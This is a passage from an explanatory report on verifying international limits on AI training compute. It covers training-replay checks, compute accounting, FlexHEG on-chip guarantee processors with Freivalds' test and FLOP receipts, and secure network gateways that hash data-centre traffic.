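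This rule does not fit fine-tuning, which starts from an existing model instead of random weights. The verifier then needs either a verified transcript for the earlier model or an agreement to accept that model as given. Su and colleagues assume the latter.

The remaining reply is to keep the tests secret. A prover then has to commit to its transcript without knowing how the verifier will examine it, which may deter cheating even if each test is imperfect. Shavit compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which does not disclose all its methods. Between rival states, however, an accusation that rests on an undisclosed test will not persuade anyone else, and once the verifier explains the test, the prover can prepare for it next time.

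### Looking for traces of the declared data

Choi and colleagues also looked for tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment. A language model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts that text. To measure how strongly the model has memorised a text, they take its average loss on held-out texts, which it has never trained on, and subtract its loss on the text in question. In their experiments, memorisation jumped just after the model trained on a text and then faded. So if the prover has declared the true data for a segment, memorisation of those texts should jump most at the checkpoint that ends the segment. The verifier can look for this by running the model on 1% of the texts, without retraining anything.

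The same measurements give an upper limit on how much of the declared data the prover skipped. The limit uses a threshold, set at the jump size that 10% of held-out texts fall below. If the prover skipped a whole segment, about 10% of the segment's texts should fall below the threshold too. If only 2% do, the prover skipped at most about a fifth of the segment.

Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words), saving a checkpoint every 1,000 of 18,000 steps. They also examined published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, with up to 1 billion weights. The memorisation pattern was clearer in larger models, though it weakened near the end of training. Together with the existing checks, the new tests exposed the false transcripts the researchers tried. The tests could also tell an honest segment from one in which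 the prover had skipped 5% of the data. When run on 1% of the texts, they took 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

Undeclared data are harder to detect because the verifier cannot measure how well a model has memorised texts the verifier does not know about, but retraining can still reveal such data. When Choi and colleagues added 5% undeclared program code to a single segment, the replayed weights ended noticeably further from the reported ones than they did in honest repetitions. Small additions can still go undetected. The method does not cover reinforcement learning, and Choi and colleagues say it cannot yet detect copyright violations or hidden backdoors.

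They call their tests heuristics and do not claim to meet Shavit's definition. The tests partly provide the proof of real work that Baker and colleagues asked for, since they detect the known forgeries, but nobody has shown that they would detect every forgery.

### Which parts to rerun, and how close is close enough

In most later work, the verifier is a company that pays a cloud provider to fine-tune a model and wants to check whether the provider did the work as agreed.

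*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system for customers who are not allowed to see the model's weights. It divides a run into blocks by training step and by layer, so one block might cover four layers over eight steps. The provider saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the customer. A block's inputs determine everything computed inside it, so the customer can have a single block rerun without loading the whole model. The rerun takes place in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of an ordinary processor that the provider cannot read or tamper with.

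Suppose a run has *N* blocks, of which *k* are false, and the customer checks a random share π of them. The probability of missing all the false ones is

*C*(*N* − *k*, ⌊π*N*⌋) / *C*(*N*, ⌊π*N*⌋) ≈ (1 − π)ᵏ ≈ e^(−π*k*).

*C*(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* things from *n*, and ⌊π*N*⌋, which is π*N* rounded down, is the number of blocks checked. The fraction is the number of selections that contain no false block divided by the number of all possible selections. If 100 of 1,000 blocks are false, a check of ten blocks misses every false one with probability 900/1,000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991, or about 0.35, so the chance of detection is about 65%.

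If only one block is false, the chance of detection is π. Jin and colleagues calculate that a customer who checks 5% of the blocks has an 87% chance of catching a provider that skipped a quarter of the training steps. If the provider instead changes a tenth of the weights in a single step, a customer who checks half the blocks has only a 50% chance of catching it.

Jin and colleagues tested AFTUNE on models with up to 14 billion weights. For the largest, Qwen3-14B, recording slowed training by 11% to 28%, depending on block size. Larger blocks require less recording, but rounding differences build up over the longer replay. With training in a common 16-bit format, these differences were still orders of magnitude smaller than the weight changes required for a successful manipulation.

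Su and colleagues focus on the tolerance. In their system, OVIG, the verifier retrains a segment, then uses the same data to compute the gradient at both its own end point and the provider's. The gradient is the direction in which training would next move each weight. The verifier compares gradients because some steps in training, such as capping very large updates, can hide a deviation in the weights. It also compares the whole distribution of differences, from the smallest to the largest, because a single distance can hide a large change to a few weights.

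Su and colleagues replayed training on ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD, to measure how much honest results differ. In their main tests, limits calibrated on the first 100 steps wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of the next 3,000 honest steps. At that rate, if errors are independent, about one honest provider in ten would fail an audit of 25 segments, so they multiply the limits by three for actual use. The system then rejected every altered segment in their tests and no honest ones, although limits calibrated on one dataset wrongly rejected 1.1% of honest segments trained on another.

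They also tried a test based on the distance between weights, as in Proof-of-Learning. With segments of 2,000 steps, it missed every manipulation they tried on the language model Qwen3-4B, while the gradient test caught them all. This difference matters for large runs, where long segments are the main way to save storage.

OVIG's main tests trained only about 25 million of that model's 4 billion weights, though the limits also held for honest training of about 1 billion. Its reported overhead of 14.3% comes from a calculation for a run of a million steps. The system also needs most members of a verifier committee to be honest. It discourages cheating by making the provider forfeit a deposit, which would hardly deter a state that wants a forbidden military system.

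Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, asked whether a verifier could avoid replay by examining summary statistics, such as the average size of the gradient at each step. They carried out 2,700 training runs of small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. No detector that used only the statistics could distinguish partly invented runs from honest ones.

Replaying randomly chosen segments can expose a false training run. If a tenth of a run's segments are false and the verifier reruns ten at random, at most 35% of such runs should pass by the sampling formula, and Nguyen and colleagues measured between 31% and 49%. If three tenths are false, 3% should pass, and they measured 2% to 4%. The pass rates above the expected values were mostly due to chance, but one false run passed because the tolerance was too loose. They had set the tolerance at ten times the largest error in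 the verifier's own honest replays. For one type of image network, that tolerance ranged from 5% to 84% of the distance the weights moved in a segment. At 84%, a replay can miss the reported weights by almost as much as the weights moved in the whole segment and still count as a match.

### From small models to frontier runs

| Work | Largest model tested | What the verifier reruns |
|---|---|---|
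| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million weights | The whole run |
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion (124 million for retraining) | Random or suspicious segments |
| Jin and colleagues | 14 billion | Blocks of a few layers and steps |
| Su and colleagues | 4 billion, mostly with 25 million in training | Random segments |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 500,000 | Ten random segments, after a full run of its own |

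Comparing the number of weights understates how much smaller Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run was than frontier training runs. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, their run took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Grok 4 is about 76 million times larger.

Some of the difficulty at that scale is practical. If 16,000 chips train a model and save a checkpoint every hour, one segment contains 16,000 chip-hours of work. A trusted cluster of 128 similar chips would need more than five days to replay it, even if the work divided perfectly. Choi and colleagues suggest that the prover could instead rerun the chosen segment in its own data centre and save checkpoints more often. The verifier would then choose again among the shorter segments. With a checkpoint every 36 seconds, the cluster could replay a segment in 75 minutes. They do not test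 this procedure. The verifier also needs suitable chips, which may be impossible to obtain if the prover uses its own proprietary design.

Reinforcement learning is a more basic obstacle because the model trains on answers it generated. A verifier would have to replay inference as well as training to check that the declared model produced those answers.

None of these problems rules out replay at large scale. The relative overhead of recording fell as models grew in Jin and colleagues' tests, and the memorisation pattern became stronger. But all the evidence comes from runs that are tiny by current standards, while a treaty would focus on frontier runs.

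### From the declared work to everything else

A verified transcript shows that the prover did the declared work, but a limit on training also requires evidence that it did little else. That is the purpose of compute accounting, which subtracts the verified work from what the prover's chips could have done:

unexplained computation = *C* × *a* × *u* × *t* − verified computation.

*C* is the number of chips, *a* is the FLOP each can perform in a day at its rated speed, *t* is the number of days, and *u* is the share of the rated speed the chips can reach in practice. The verifier can work out the last term fairly accurately from the size of each model and the number of tokens in its transcript, but *u* and *C* are harder to determine.

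A prover with 100,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days at full rated speed. Suppose the verified transcripts add up to 40% of that. This may be a complete account, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. But if well-written software could have reached 45%, the prover could have performed another 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the entire run to be detected in Shavit's example (9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP). To rule out such a run, the verifier has to know the achievable efficiency to within about four percentage points. Assuming full speed would not solve the problem, because even an honest prover would then appear to be hiding more than half of its computation.

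A verifier that reruns a segment on the same type and number of chips also learns how long the work takes. If the prover reported ten hours and the replay takes six, the other four hours are unexplained. But the replay only times the declared program, and a prover could declare a slower program than it needed.

If every chip takes snapshots at random moments, the share of snapshots that match declared jobs estimates the share of chip time those jobs occupied, regardless of how efficiently they ran. If 3,000 randomly chosen snapshots all match verified transcripts, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand of all snapshots would fail to match. For 100,000 chips, that could still leave as much unexplained time as about 100 chips working continuously. At full speed for a year, those 100 chips could perform about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the total for the run in Shavit's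 example.

This requires a transcript for every job that a sampled chip worked on, including small experiments. Shavit notes that without one, the verifier cannot tell whether a shard came from a large run or a small one. He would like a less burdensome way to prove that a chip took part only in a short run, but leaves it to later research. The verifier must also check the time chips spend answering users' questions, or a large amount of chip time will go unexplained. A match shows only that the chip's memory held the declared weights when the snapshot was taken, so the estimate assumes that a chip holding a job's weights was working on that job alone.

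Neither method covers chips the verifier does not know about. If the verifier missed 1% of a world stock equivalent to 20.2 million H100s, the missing chips running at full speed could complete about a dozen training runs the size of Grok 4's in a year, and checks on the known chips would still find no discrepancy.

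## Logging a chip's operations at its memory

Replay works only if the prover can produce a full history of the run and the verifier can repeat parts of it. A device beside the chip could instead check individual operations as the chip carries them out, and log the ones it has checked. It could cover reinforcement learning, the use of trained models and even the climate simulations that Shavit's firmware could not distinguish from training, all without having to find a model's weights in memory, because these workloads all consist of a few kinds of operation on blocks of numbers.

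The most detailed plans for such a device come from the reports on Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), a series that includes Petrie and Aarne's work on an enclosed processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) credits the original idea to David Dalrymple, a member of the group, who wanted chips that would enforce internationally agreed rules by themselves and report nothing to any authority. The group came to think this infeasible, at least for early versions, partly because a chip cannot observe what its user intends. The 2025 design therefore also allows for chips that only produce evidence about the work they do.

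### Where the recorder could sit

The FlexHEG reports call the small processor in the accelerator's enclosure the guarantee processor. What it can see depends on its position.

| Position | What it sees | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| On the accelerator chip | Potentially everything | Needs the chip designer's help |
| Beneath the HBM | Traffic between processor and memory | Needs new memory and new accelerators |
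| In the network card | Traffic to the wider network, and memory contents on request | Depends on other components when it reads memory |
| In a server-management module | Power use, and perhaps memory contents on request | Sits off the main data path, so false readings are easier |

Each NVIDIA GPU reportedly already contains 10 to 40 small management processors, and Petrie and Aarne note that some of them can access everything on the chip. A firmware update might let them record the chip's operations, but NVIDIA would have to sign it, and outsiders would find it hard to check how firmware behaves on a proprietary chip.

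*Guaranteeable Memory*, a 2025 workshop paper by Petrie, proposes putting the recorder under the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in an open-source chiplet (a small chip that shares a package with others). The chiplet would observe memory traffic directly and could sign statements about memory snapshots like Shavit's, the instructions sent to the accelerator, and the results of random checks on declared calculations and transfers. Leading accelerators share the HBM standard, so one design might suit chips from several makers. An intruder would also have trouble reaching a chiplet under the memory. Petrie wants a verifier to be able to rely on the recorder without trusting anything else in the machine, including the accelerator. HBM has little or no programmable logic today, but Petrie and Aarne report that Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to add some to make accelerators more efficient.

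Petrie and Aarne prefer the network card for an outside group without the chip designers' help, since data centres can replace it. Amazon already puts its own cards in NVIDIA's NVL72 racks. A modern card handles up to 100 GB/s, a thirtieth of the H100's memory traffic, and can also request the contents of HBM. But those requests pass through other components, so a sophisticated operator might be able to falsify the answers. NVIDIA's Confidential Computing also currently blocks such requests from outside devices. The 72 accelerators in an NVL72 rack also exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the network card.

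### From declarations to a log

A compute graph is a list of operations and data transfers that shows how each block of data was produced. For one step of a language model, it might record that a chip multiplied a block of weights *W* by a block of intermediate results *X* to get *Y*, applied a simple function to *Y* to get *Z*, and sent *Z* to a neighbouring chip. A verifier can use the graph to trace *Z* back to *W* and *X*, and then to the operations that produced them.

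In Petrie and Aarne's design, the developer's software declares the graph and the guarantee processor tests it:

1. The host computer or the accelerator declares an operation, including which memory blocks it reads and writes, their dimensions and the number format.
2. The accelerator carries out the operation.
3. The guarantee processor picks a random part of the result, reads the inputs for that part and recomputes it.
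4. If the two results agree, the guarantee processor adds the operation to its log.
5. When a block moves to another chip, the guarantee processors at both ends use cryptography to confirm that it arrived unaltered, or compare their logs of what each memory held.

A verifier who trusts the accelerator to follow instructions could skip the recomputation and log the kernels directly. For an untrusted accelerator, Petrie and Aarne want a guarantee processor at least as fast as one of the 192 computing units on NVIDIA's Blackwell chip, so that it could recompute about 0.5% of the work.

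Software could use the finished graph to count the operations behind a model or the chips that worked on it. Petrie and Aarne hope later versions could recognise reinforcement learning, measure how long a model reasons before it answers, or confirm that a safety evaluation ran properly. These checks would use the operations themselves, whereas automatic classification infers the type of work from general patterns.

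### Static and dynamic declarations

A developer can declare the whole graph before the work starts or declare each operation as it happens. With the first method, static declaration, the guarantee processor can examine the whole graph and refuse a forbidden job before it begins. Static declaration suits work that runs the same operations regardless of the data, such as running an ordinary model for a fixed number of steps. Common AI software such as PyTorch can already produce static graphs.

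In many large models, the computation varies from token to token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token. Because the selection isn't known until the router has processed the token, a standard static graph cannot list the multiplications or the transfers between the chips that hold the experts. The developer could declare every expert for every token, but that would overstate the weights in use by a factor of about 18.

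Dynamic declaration avoids this problem because the log only has to contain the path the model took. If the router sends a token to experts 3 and 17, the software declares the multiplications for those two. The log also contains the router's calculation, so the guarantee processor could check that the router's scores selected those experts.

Rice's theorem is also a theoretical reason to prefer this method, since it proves that no general procedure can decide from a program's text alone whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property. Petrie and Aarne are unsure how much this matters for real AI workloads, but a record of completed operations avoids the issue. However, the guarantee processor may discover a forbidden job only after part of it has run. It must also process declarations at the accelerator's speed, and a large cluster's log grows too fast for each device to store a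 full copy.

Petrie and Aarne think dynamic logging with automatic checks would be the most valuable breakthrough, but it needs a lot of research. As a simpler alternative, they suggest letting developers use the chip only through a software library that cannot express forbidden work. This would make checks easier, but developers would have to adapt their programs to the library.

### Checking one multiplication

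Suppose the accelerator multiplies two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, *W* and *X*, and reports the product *Y*. Each of the 16.8 million numbers in *Y* takes 4,096 multiplications, so the whole product takes 4,096³, or about 69 billion. A guarantee processor that recomputes one number in 192 checks about 87,000 numbers. It will almost certainly find an error if one number in 10,000 is false, but if only one number in *Y* is false, the chance of finding it is about 0.5%.

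Freivalds' test, published in 1977, checks the whole product at once. The checker picks a random vector *r*, a column of 4,096 numbers, and compares *Yr* with *W*(*Xr*). If *Y* = *WX*, the two must be equal. The checker multiplies *X* by *r* and then *W* by the result, so it never has to multiply *W* by *X*. The test needs three products of a matrix and a vector, or 3 × 4,096² ≈ 50 million multiplications, which is about 1,400 times (4,096/3) fewer than the full product needs.

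For example, let *W* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *X* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the accelerator reports a matrix *Y* with 51 in place of 50. If *r* = (1, 1), then *Xr* is (11, 15) and *W*(*Xr*) is (41, 93), but *Yr* is (41, 94), so the test detects the error. If *r* = (1, 0), both *W*(*Xr*) and *Yr* are (19, 43), and the test misses the error because the zero in *r* cancels the second column of *Y*, where the error is.

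In general, let *D* = *Y* − *WX*. If *Y* is wrong, *D* has a nonzero entry in some row *i* and column *j*. For any choice of the other entries of *r*, at most one value of *r*ⱼ makes entry *i* of *Dr* zero. If each entry of *r* is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a false product therefore passes with probability at most 1/2. The probability that it passes *t* tests with independent vectors is at most 2⁻ᵗ. Twenty tests bring this bound below one in a million and still take about 68 times less computation than the full multiplication. Drawing each entry from *m* equally likely values gives a bound of 1/*m* for a single test.

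The bound holds only if the prover fixes *Y* before it can learn *r*, so the guarantee processor must choose *r* itself and keep it secret. The checker also needs the matrices. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) points out that a hash or other commitment alone does not let an auditor run the test on secret weights. The paper uses the test only as a separate diagnostic in its own system for verifying a model's answers.

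A device under the HBM would have the matrices, but reading them may take longer than the arithmetic. At two bytes per number, *W*, *X* and *Y* together take up about 100 MB. A network card reading 100 GB/s would need a millisecond to fetch them, about seven times as long as an H100 at full speed takes to do the multiplication. Recomputing one number of *Y* requires only one row of *W* and one column of *X*, or about 16 KB. Freivalds' test therefore suits a recorder at the memory much better than one in the network card.

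### What rounding does to the test

The proof of the bound assumes exact arithmetic, but accelerators round their results. Suppose every number in *Y* is close to 23 and the chip stores it in the 16-bit format from the earlier rounding example, where neighbouring values near 23 are 0.0156 apart. Rounding can then change each correctly computed number by up to 0.0078. Multiplying *Y* by a vector of zeros and ones adds up about 2,048 of these numbers in each row, so the two sides will typically differ by about 0.2 even if the guarantee processor makes no errors of its own.

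An H100 at full speed could produce over 7,000 such products a second, each with 4,096 rows to compare, so the tolerance has to be loose to avoid false alarms. A tolerance of 2 would almost never reject a correctly computed product, but it would also accept a single number that was wrong by 1, or about 4%, and repeating the check twenty times would not help. When the guarantee processor recomputes a single number, it can use a tolerance of 0.0156, which is over a hundred times stricter.

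The simpler method, recomputing a few numbers, may be enough to catch undeclared work. If a prover ran a quite different multiplication from the declared one, nearly every number would be wrong, so recomputing ten of them would expose it. Freivalds' test is more useful for detecting many small changes across a matrix, provided that they add up to more than the tolerance.

Whole-number arithmetic would restore the exact bound, but it changes the model's outputs. Lim and Yong convert language models to a fixed-point format, which represents fractions as scaled whole numbers. Their converted model had the same most likely next token as the original at about 85% of 334,705 test positions. A developer may not accept that much change just to make a model easier to check.

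### Receipts that travel with the data

Thousands of chips contribute to a finished model and pass intermediate results to each other, so checks on single operations do not show how much computation went into it. In Petrie and colleagues' design, each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to the data it sends, listing the work and input data that produced it. If chips A, B and C contributed *X*, *Y* and *Z* FLOP, a later receipt can give the sum. The final receipt might show only that the total was below an agreed limit, so that the verifier learns whether the model complied but not exactly how much computation it took.

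Adding up the totals on the receipts would count some work twice. In Petrie and Aarne's example, chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its own result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000. Their solution is to keep a separate count for each chip:

| Event | A's log | B's log |
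|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 FLOP | A 2,000 | B 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A 2,000 | A 2,000, B 0 |
| B performs 1,000 FLOP | A 2,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A 2,000, B 1,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 |

When a receipt arrives, the guarantee processor compares it with its own log, keeps the higher count for each chip, and adds these counts to get the total, here 3,000. After a power cut long enough to erase its memory, a chip restarts its count from zero under a new identification number. Each entry takes 28 bytes, so a log of a million chips takes about 30 MB. Petrie and Aarne consider this small compared with the gigabytes that chips typically exchange. The log would be a heavier burden on short messages, and they suggest that some devices could summarise the counts for whole groups of chips.

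A chip may also keep computing while it sends a long message, which would make the count on the receipt too low by the time the message ends. The guarantee processor can add an allowance to the count in advance and stop the transmission if the chip exceeds it. These allowances don't accumulate, because the receiver keeps the highest count from each chip instead of adding that chip's counts together.

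The result is close to an upper limit on the computation behind a model. It includes everything a contributing chip did between its last restart and its contribution, even irrelevant work. It may miss work that never leads to a message, such as failed attempts to generate training examples. This may matter for reinforcement learning, where a model produces many answers and the trainer may discard some of them.

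Data from outside the cluster need separate treatment because they could contain the results of uncounted computation. Petrie and Aarne would log a hash of all incoming data and have an auditor confirm where the data came from, perhaps by checking that people wrote them. This has become less practical as developers train on more model-generated text, though such text could come with its own receipts. Their other option is to delay incoming data. They estimate that if the system stopped each job at 10²⁶ FLOP and delayed outside data by three months, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP through successive jobs would take at least 30 months.

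The hashes could also help a developer prove later which data it used. The developer could show that it did not use some forbidden material by proving that all its data came from audited collections.

Receipts would also make compute accounting easier, because the verifier could subtract the verified work from a count of what each chip did, instead of having to estimate how efficiently the prover's software could have run. Petrie and Aarne suggest getting that count from the accelerator's own counters, its kernels or its power use. The first two again require some trust in the accelerator.

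### Hardware, timing and hidden state

Petrie and Aarne estimate that designers would need one to four years to add the recorder to all leading chips, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. Scher and Thiergart expect that new chips would take two to five years, including the time to replace the existing stock, and that adding an enclosed processor to existing chips or servers would take one to three years. The chiplet under the HBM would need new hardware, but a new network card could go into existing servers.

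The enclosure also has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip and allow for repairs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. An enclosure that nobody may open after it leaves the factory needs spare chips inside. Petrie and Aarne point out that a larger enclosure is quicker to develop, but an intruder who opens it reaches many chips at once.

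The guarantee processor has to read memory at the right moment. If it reads too early, the result may be unfinished, and if it reads too late, another operation may have overwritten it. This is harder because accelerators calculate and communicate at the same time. Forcing them to wait for every check would waste chip time, while badly timed checks could let false declarations through. Petrie and Aarne want researchers to measure the exact timing of kernels and memory changes on several types of accelerator before anyone settles on a protocol.

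A result can also depend on hidden state inside the accelerator that the guarantee processor cannot access, such as numbers in the accelerator's own small memories or the state of a random-number generator. Developers also combine several operations into one kernel so the intermediate results never reach HBM. A recorder at the memory could then check only the combined operation, and only if the developer declared every hidden input.

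### Who makes the recorder

The verifier may not trust the manufacturer, as with Shavit's firmware. Baker and colleagues count this among the severe security problems of on-chip verification. A state subject to checks may even help design or manufacture the recorder, which would give it a chance to introduce weaknesses.

Petrie and Aarne suggest three ways to build trust:

- **Check chips against the design.** Inspectors can scan randomly chosen chips and compare them with the published design.
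- **Use FPGAs.** These are chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Their regular structure makes physical irregularities easier to find, and the parties can audit the configuration publicly.
- **Combine processors from different manufacturers.** Three of them can run the same check and decide by majority, though one compromised processor might still be able to disrupt the accelerator.

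Petrie and colleagues add that inspectors could take sampled components apart to compare them with the design, and that the key parts might need to be made in separate factories under extensive oversight. If a prover altered the recorders on only the 15,900 chips it needs for a run of Grok 4's size, out of 10 million worldwide, inspectors would have to destroy about 1,900 randomly chosen chips for a 95% chance of finding an altered one, according to the sampling formula. This assumes that they recognise every alteration. A flaw in the published design would be in every chip, so more samples would not make it easier to recognise.

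Cryptographic proofs could reduce the need to trust a recorder's manufacturer, but they are slow. Lim and Yong divided one computation by Llama-2-70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, into 163 pieces and proved five of them, including two that they always check. Producing the proof took 1,259 seconds. Checking it took 46 seconds and did not require access to the weights. If exactly one of the other 161 pieces had been false, the sample would have included it less than 2% of the time.

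### Estimates and prototypes

Petrie and Aarne think that a team outside the chip companies could develop a working FlexHEG system for 10 million to 100 million dollars. They divide the work into four projects:

| Project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Enclosure that reveals tampering | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | 2–4 to study existing processors, 10–40 to design a new one |
| Accurate compute graph | about 24 |
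| Automatic checks of the graph | 4 for basic checks, at least 10 for advanced ones |

These figures add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining the parts. If the system proved easy to fit to current hardware, data centres could have it in two to four years. Otherwise they would have to wait for accelerator designers to build it in. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the big data centres that companies planned to build by 2030. By their estimate, a project that began in late 2026 would deliver in late 2028 at the earliest.

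Earlier forecasts were more optimistic. In July 2024, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024) predicted convincing prototypes by the end of 2025 if research and development were well coordinated. A month later, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) reported that a proof of concept was under way, made from ordinary components for less than $5,000 a unit and not intended to meet all the security requirements. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned a FlexHEG prototype that takes detailed power measurements, but they still listed dynamic logging of operations as future research.

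## Hashing the data that enters and leaves a data centre

A recorder at the memory can observe almost everything a chip does, but every accelerator needs its own, and both sides have to trust whoever made it. Another approach is to leave the chips alone and record the traffic on the cables that connect them to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a Secure Gateway Device that hashes all the data entering or leaving a data centre. The verifier keeps the hashes and can later choose some of them and ask the prover to account for the data behind them.

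### Why record at the network

Network equipment can be installed in existing data centres. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), aims for a system that governments could deploy in weeks or months, using parts already on sale. It should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

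The other reason is that it is hard to build electronics that two rival states can both trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A manufacturer can alter a chip in ways that are hard to detect even with an electron microscope. The Secure Gateway Device therefore lets each side rely on its own processors and gives the other side a way to check what those processors do.

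The boundary of a data centre also carries far less data than the links inside it. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that 256 accelerators answering users' questions produce about 385,000 tokens a second. Each token is about 250 bytes with packaging, so the traffic comes to 0.77 gigabits a second. At that rate, 200,000 accelerators would send out about 600 gigabits a second, a twelfth of what a single H100 can exchange with other GPUs over NVLink. Cankaya allowed for 100 times as much traffic and still put the materials for the taps at $885,000, about 0.01% of what xAI's Colossus 1 data centre cost. A device at the boundary can therefore hash all the traffic, and the verifier needs to sample only when choosing what to check.

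### Where the gateway sits

Traffic from the internet usually arrives encrypted. A front-end server decrypts it, and internal switches pass the data on to the machines that run the model. The gateway sits between the front-end server and these switches, where it can hash the unencrypted data. Answers take the same route in reverse. No other cable may connect the accelerators to the outside.

In a large data centre, the gateway would probably consist of many devices working in parallel, perhaps one for each group of several thousand accelerators. Some companies also encrypt traffic inside the building. In that case, the gateway would hash the encrypted data, and the prover would keep the keys so that a trusted cluster could decrypt the data later.

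### Normalising the traffic

Networks carry data in small units called frames. Each frame has a payload, such as part of a model's answer, and headers with addresses and other delivery information. The gateway hashes only the payload, because companies rarely keep old headers and nobody could recompute a hash that included the missing headers.

The sender can still choose some header values freely and could use them to pass on information that no hash covers. Even one free bit in each of 1,000 requests a second adds up to about 10 MB a day. Cankaya and colleagues prevent this with an active warden, a device that rewrites headers as the traffic passes. It sets unused fields to zero and replaces freely chosen values with random ones. It also keeps a table of the original values so that replies still reach the right program.

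The timing of frames could carry a message too, so the warden holds them briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. A delay of 10 milliseconds would hardly bother users, since a model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token.

The replacement values have to be random because predictable ones would help outsiders hijack connections. But if one side chose them, it could use them to send messages of its own. The two sides therefore produce them together in a joint coin flip:

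1. Each side's generator picks a long list of random bits and gives the other side a hash commitment to it.
2. Once both sides have committed, they reveal their lists and check them against the commitments.
3. They combine the lists bit by bit, writing 0 where the two bits are equal and 1 where they differ.

If the prover's list begins 10110010 and the verifier's begins 01101001, the shared list begins 11011011. Neither side can steer the result, because each must commit to its own list before it learns the other's. The shared list is random as long as at least one side's generator is. The two sides prepare the values in advance and the warden uses them in strict order, so generating them does not slow the traffic.

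### How each side watches the other

An optical splitter sends part of the light in one fibre into another. The simplest type is just two glass fibres fused together, which inspectors can examine under a microscope. It contains no processor that could be working for one side. An optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, keeps an observer from interfering with the signal. With these parts, each side can check the equipment it does not trust:

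| Part | What it might do wrong | Who would notice, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Active warden | Leave hidden information in the headers | Both sides compare a copy of its output with the shared random list |
| Hash processor, on which the verifier relies | Send the prover's secrets along with the hashes | The prover receives a copy of everything it sends and recomputes the hashes |
| Re-timing device, which the prover controls | Change or hold back hashes | The verifier compares a copy of its output with what the hash processor sent |

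The prover needs the re-timing device because the verifier's hash processor could otherwise hide information in the timing of its signals or in the light that carries them. The device reads the hashes and resends them at times it sets. The prover and the verifier both record when the hashes arrive. A timestamp from the hash processor would be less safe because its last digits could also carry hidden information.

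Each side still has to trust its own processors. Cankaya notes that even a national security agency needs years to secure the supply of some components, which would make it hard to deploy in weeks or months. The working paper proposes using several very simple taps from different supply chains, which would compute the same hashes and check each other, so an attacker would have to compromise all of them.

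### One record, from capture to challenge

Suppose that one hash covers 150 frames and that each token leaves in a frame of its own. A model answers two prompts, the first with 120 tokens and the second with 70. Cankaya and colleagues use this example to show what the prover has to note down:

| Hash | Tokens from answer 1 | Tokens from answer 2 | Frames from later answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ | 1–120 | 1–30 | none |
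| *h*₂ | none | 31–70 | 110 |

The gateway sends *h*₁ and *h*₂ to the verifier, and the prover stores the prompts, the answers and this table. Months later, the verifier challenges *h*₁. The prover finds the entry and gives a trusted cluster both prompts, the 150 tokens and the details of how it ran the model. The cluster first rebuilds the frames and hashes them. If the result equals *h*₁, these are the data that left the building. The cluster then runs the declared model on the prompts to check that it produces those tokens. This check depends on how exactly inference can be replayed. For the second answer, the cluster can stop after 30 tokens. To check *h*₂, it would first have to feed those 30 tokens into the model as context for the next 40.

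Cankaya would put the trusted cluster inside the prover's data centre, so that no confidential data have to leave the building, even in encrypted form. The cluster would contain at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each set would examine the same data, and the cluster would release a verdict only if all the sets reached the same one. A small, simple processor would control the fast AI chips that rerun the computation. It would not send them the prover's claimed result, so a compromised chip could not copy it.

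The prover fails a challenge if it cannot supply data that match the hash. If the data match but the rerun gives a different answer, the prover may have lied about the work, or the equipment may be faulty. If the three sets of computers disagree, no verdict is released and the two sides have to investigate. Cankaya does not specify how an investigation would work, but wants the parties to agree on the steps in advance because a hardware fault can look like cheating.

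A hash does not show whether it covers part of an answer, a file download or an engineer's session on a server. Cankaya therefore suggests that the prover supply a manifest, a list of what each range of hashes covers. The verifier can use the manifest to direct challenges at one type of traffic. The verifier doesn't have to trust the manifest, because the trusted cluster compares its entries with the data.

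### How much data one hash should cover

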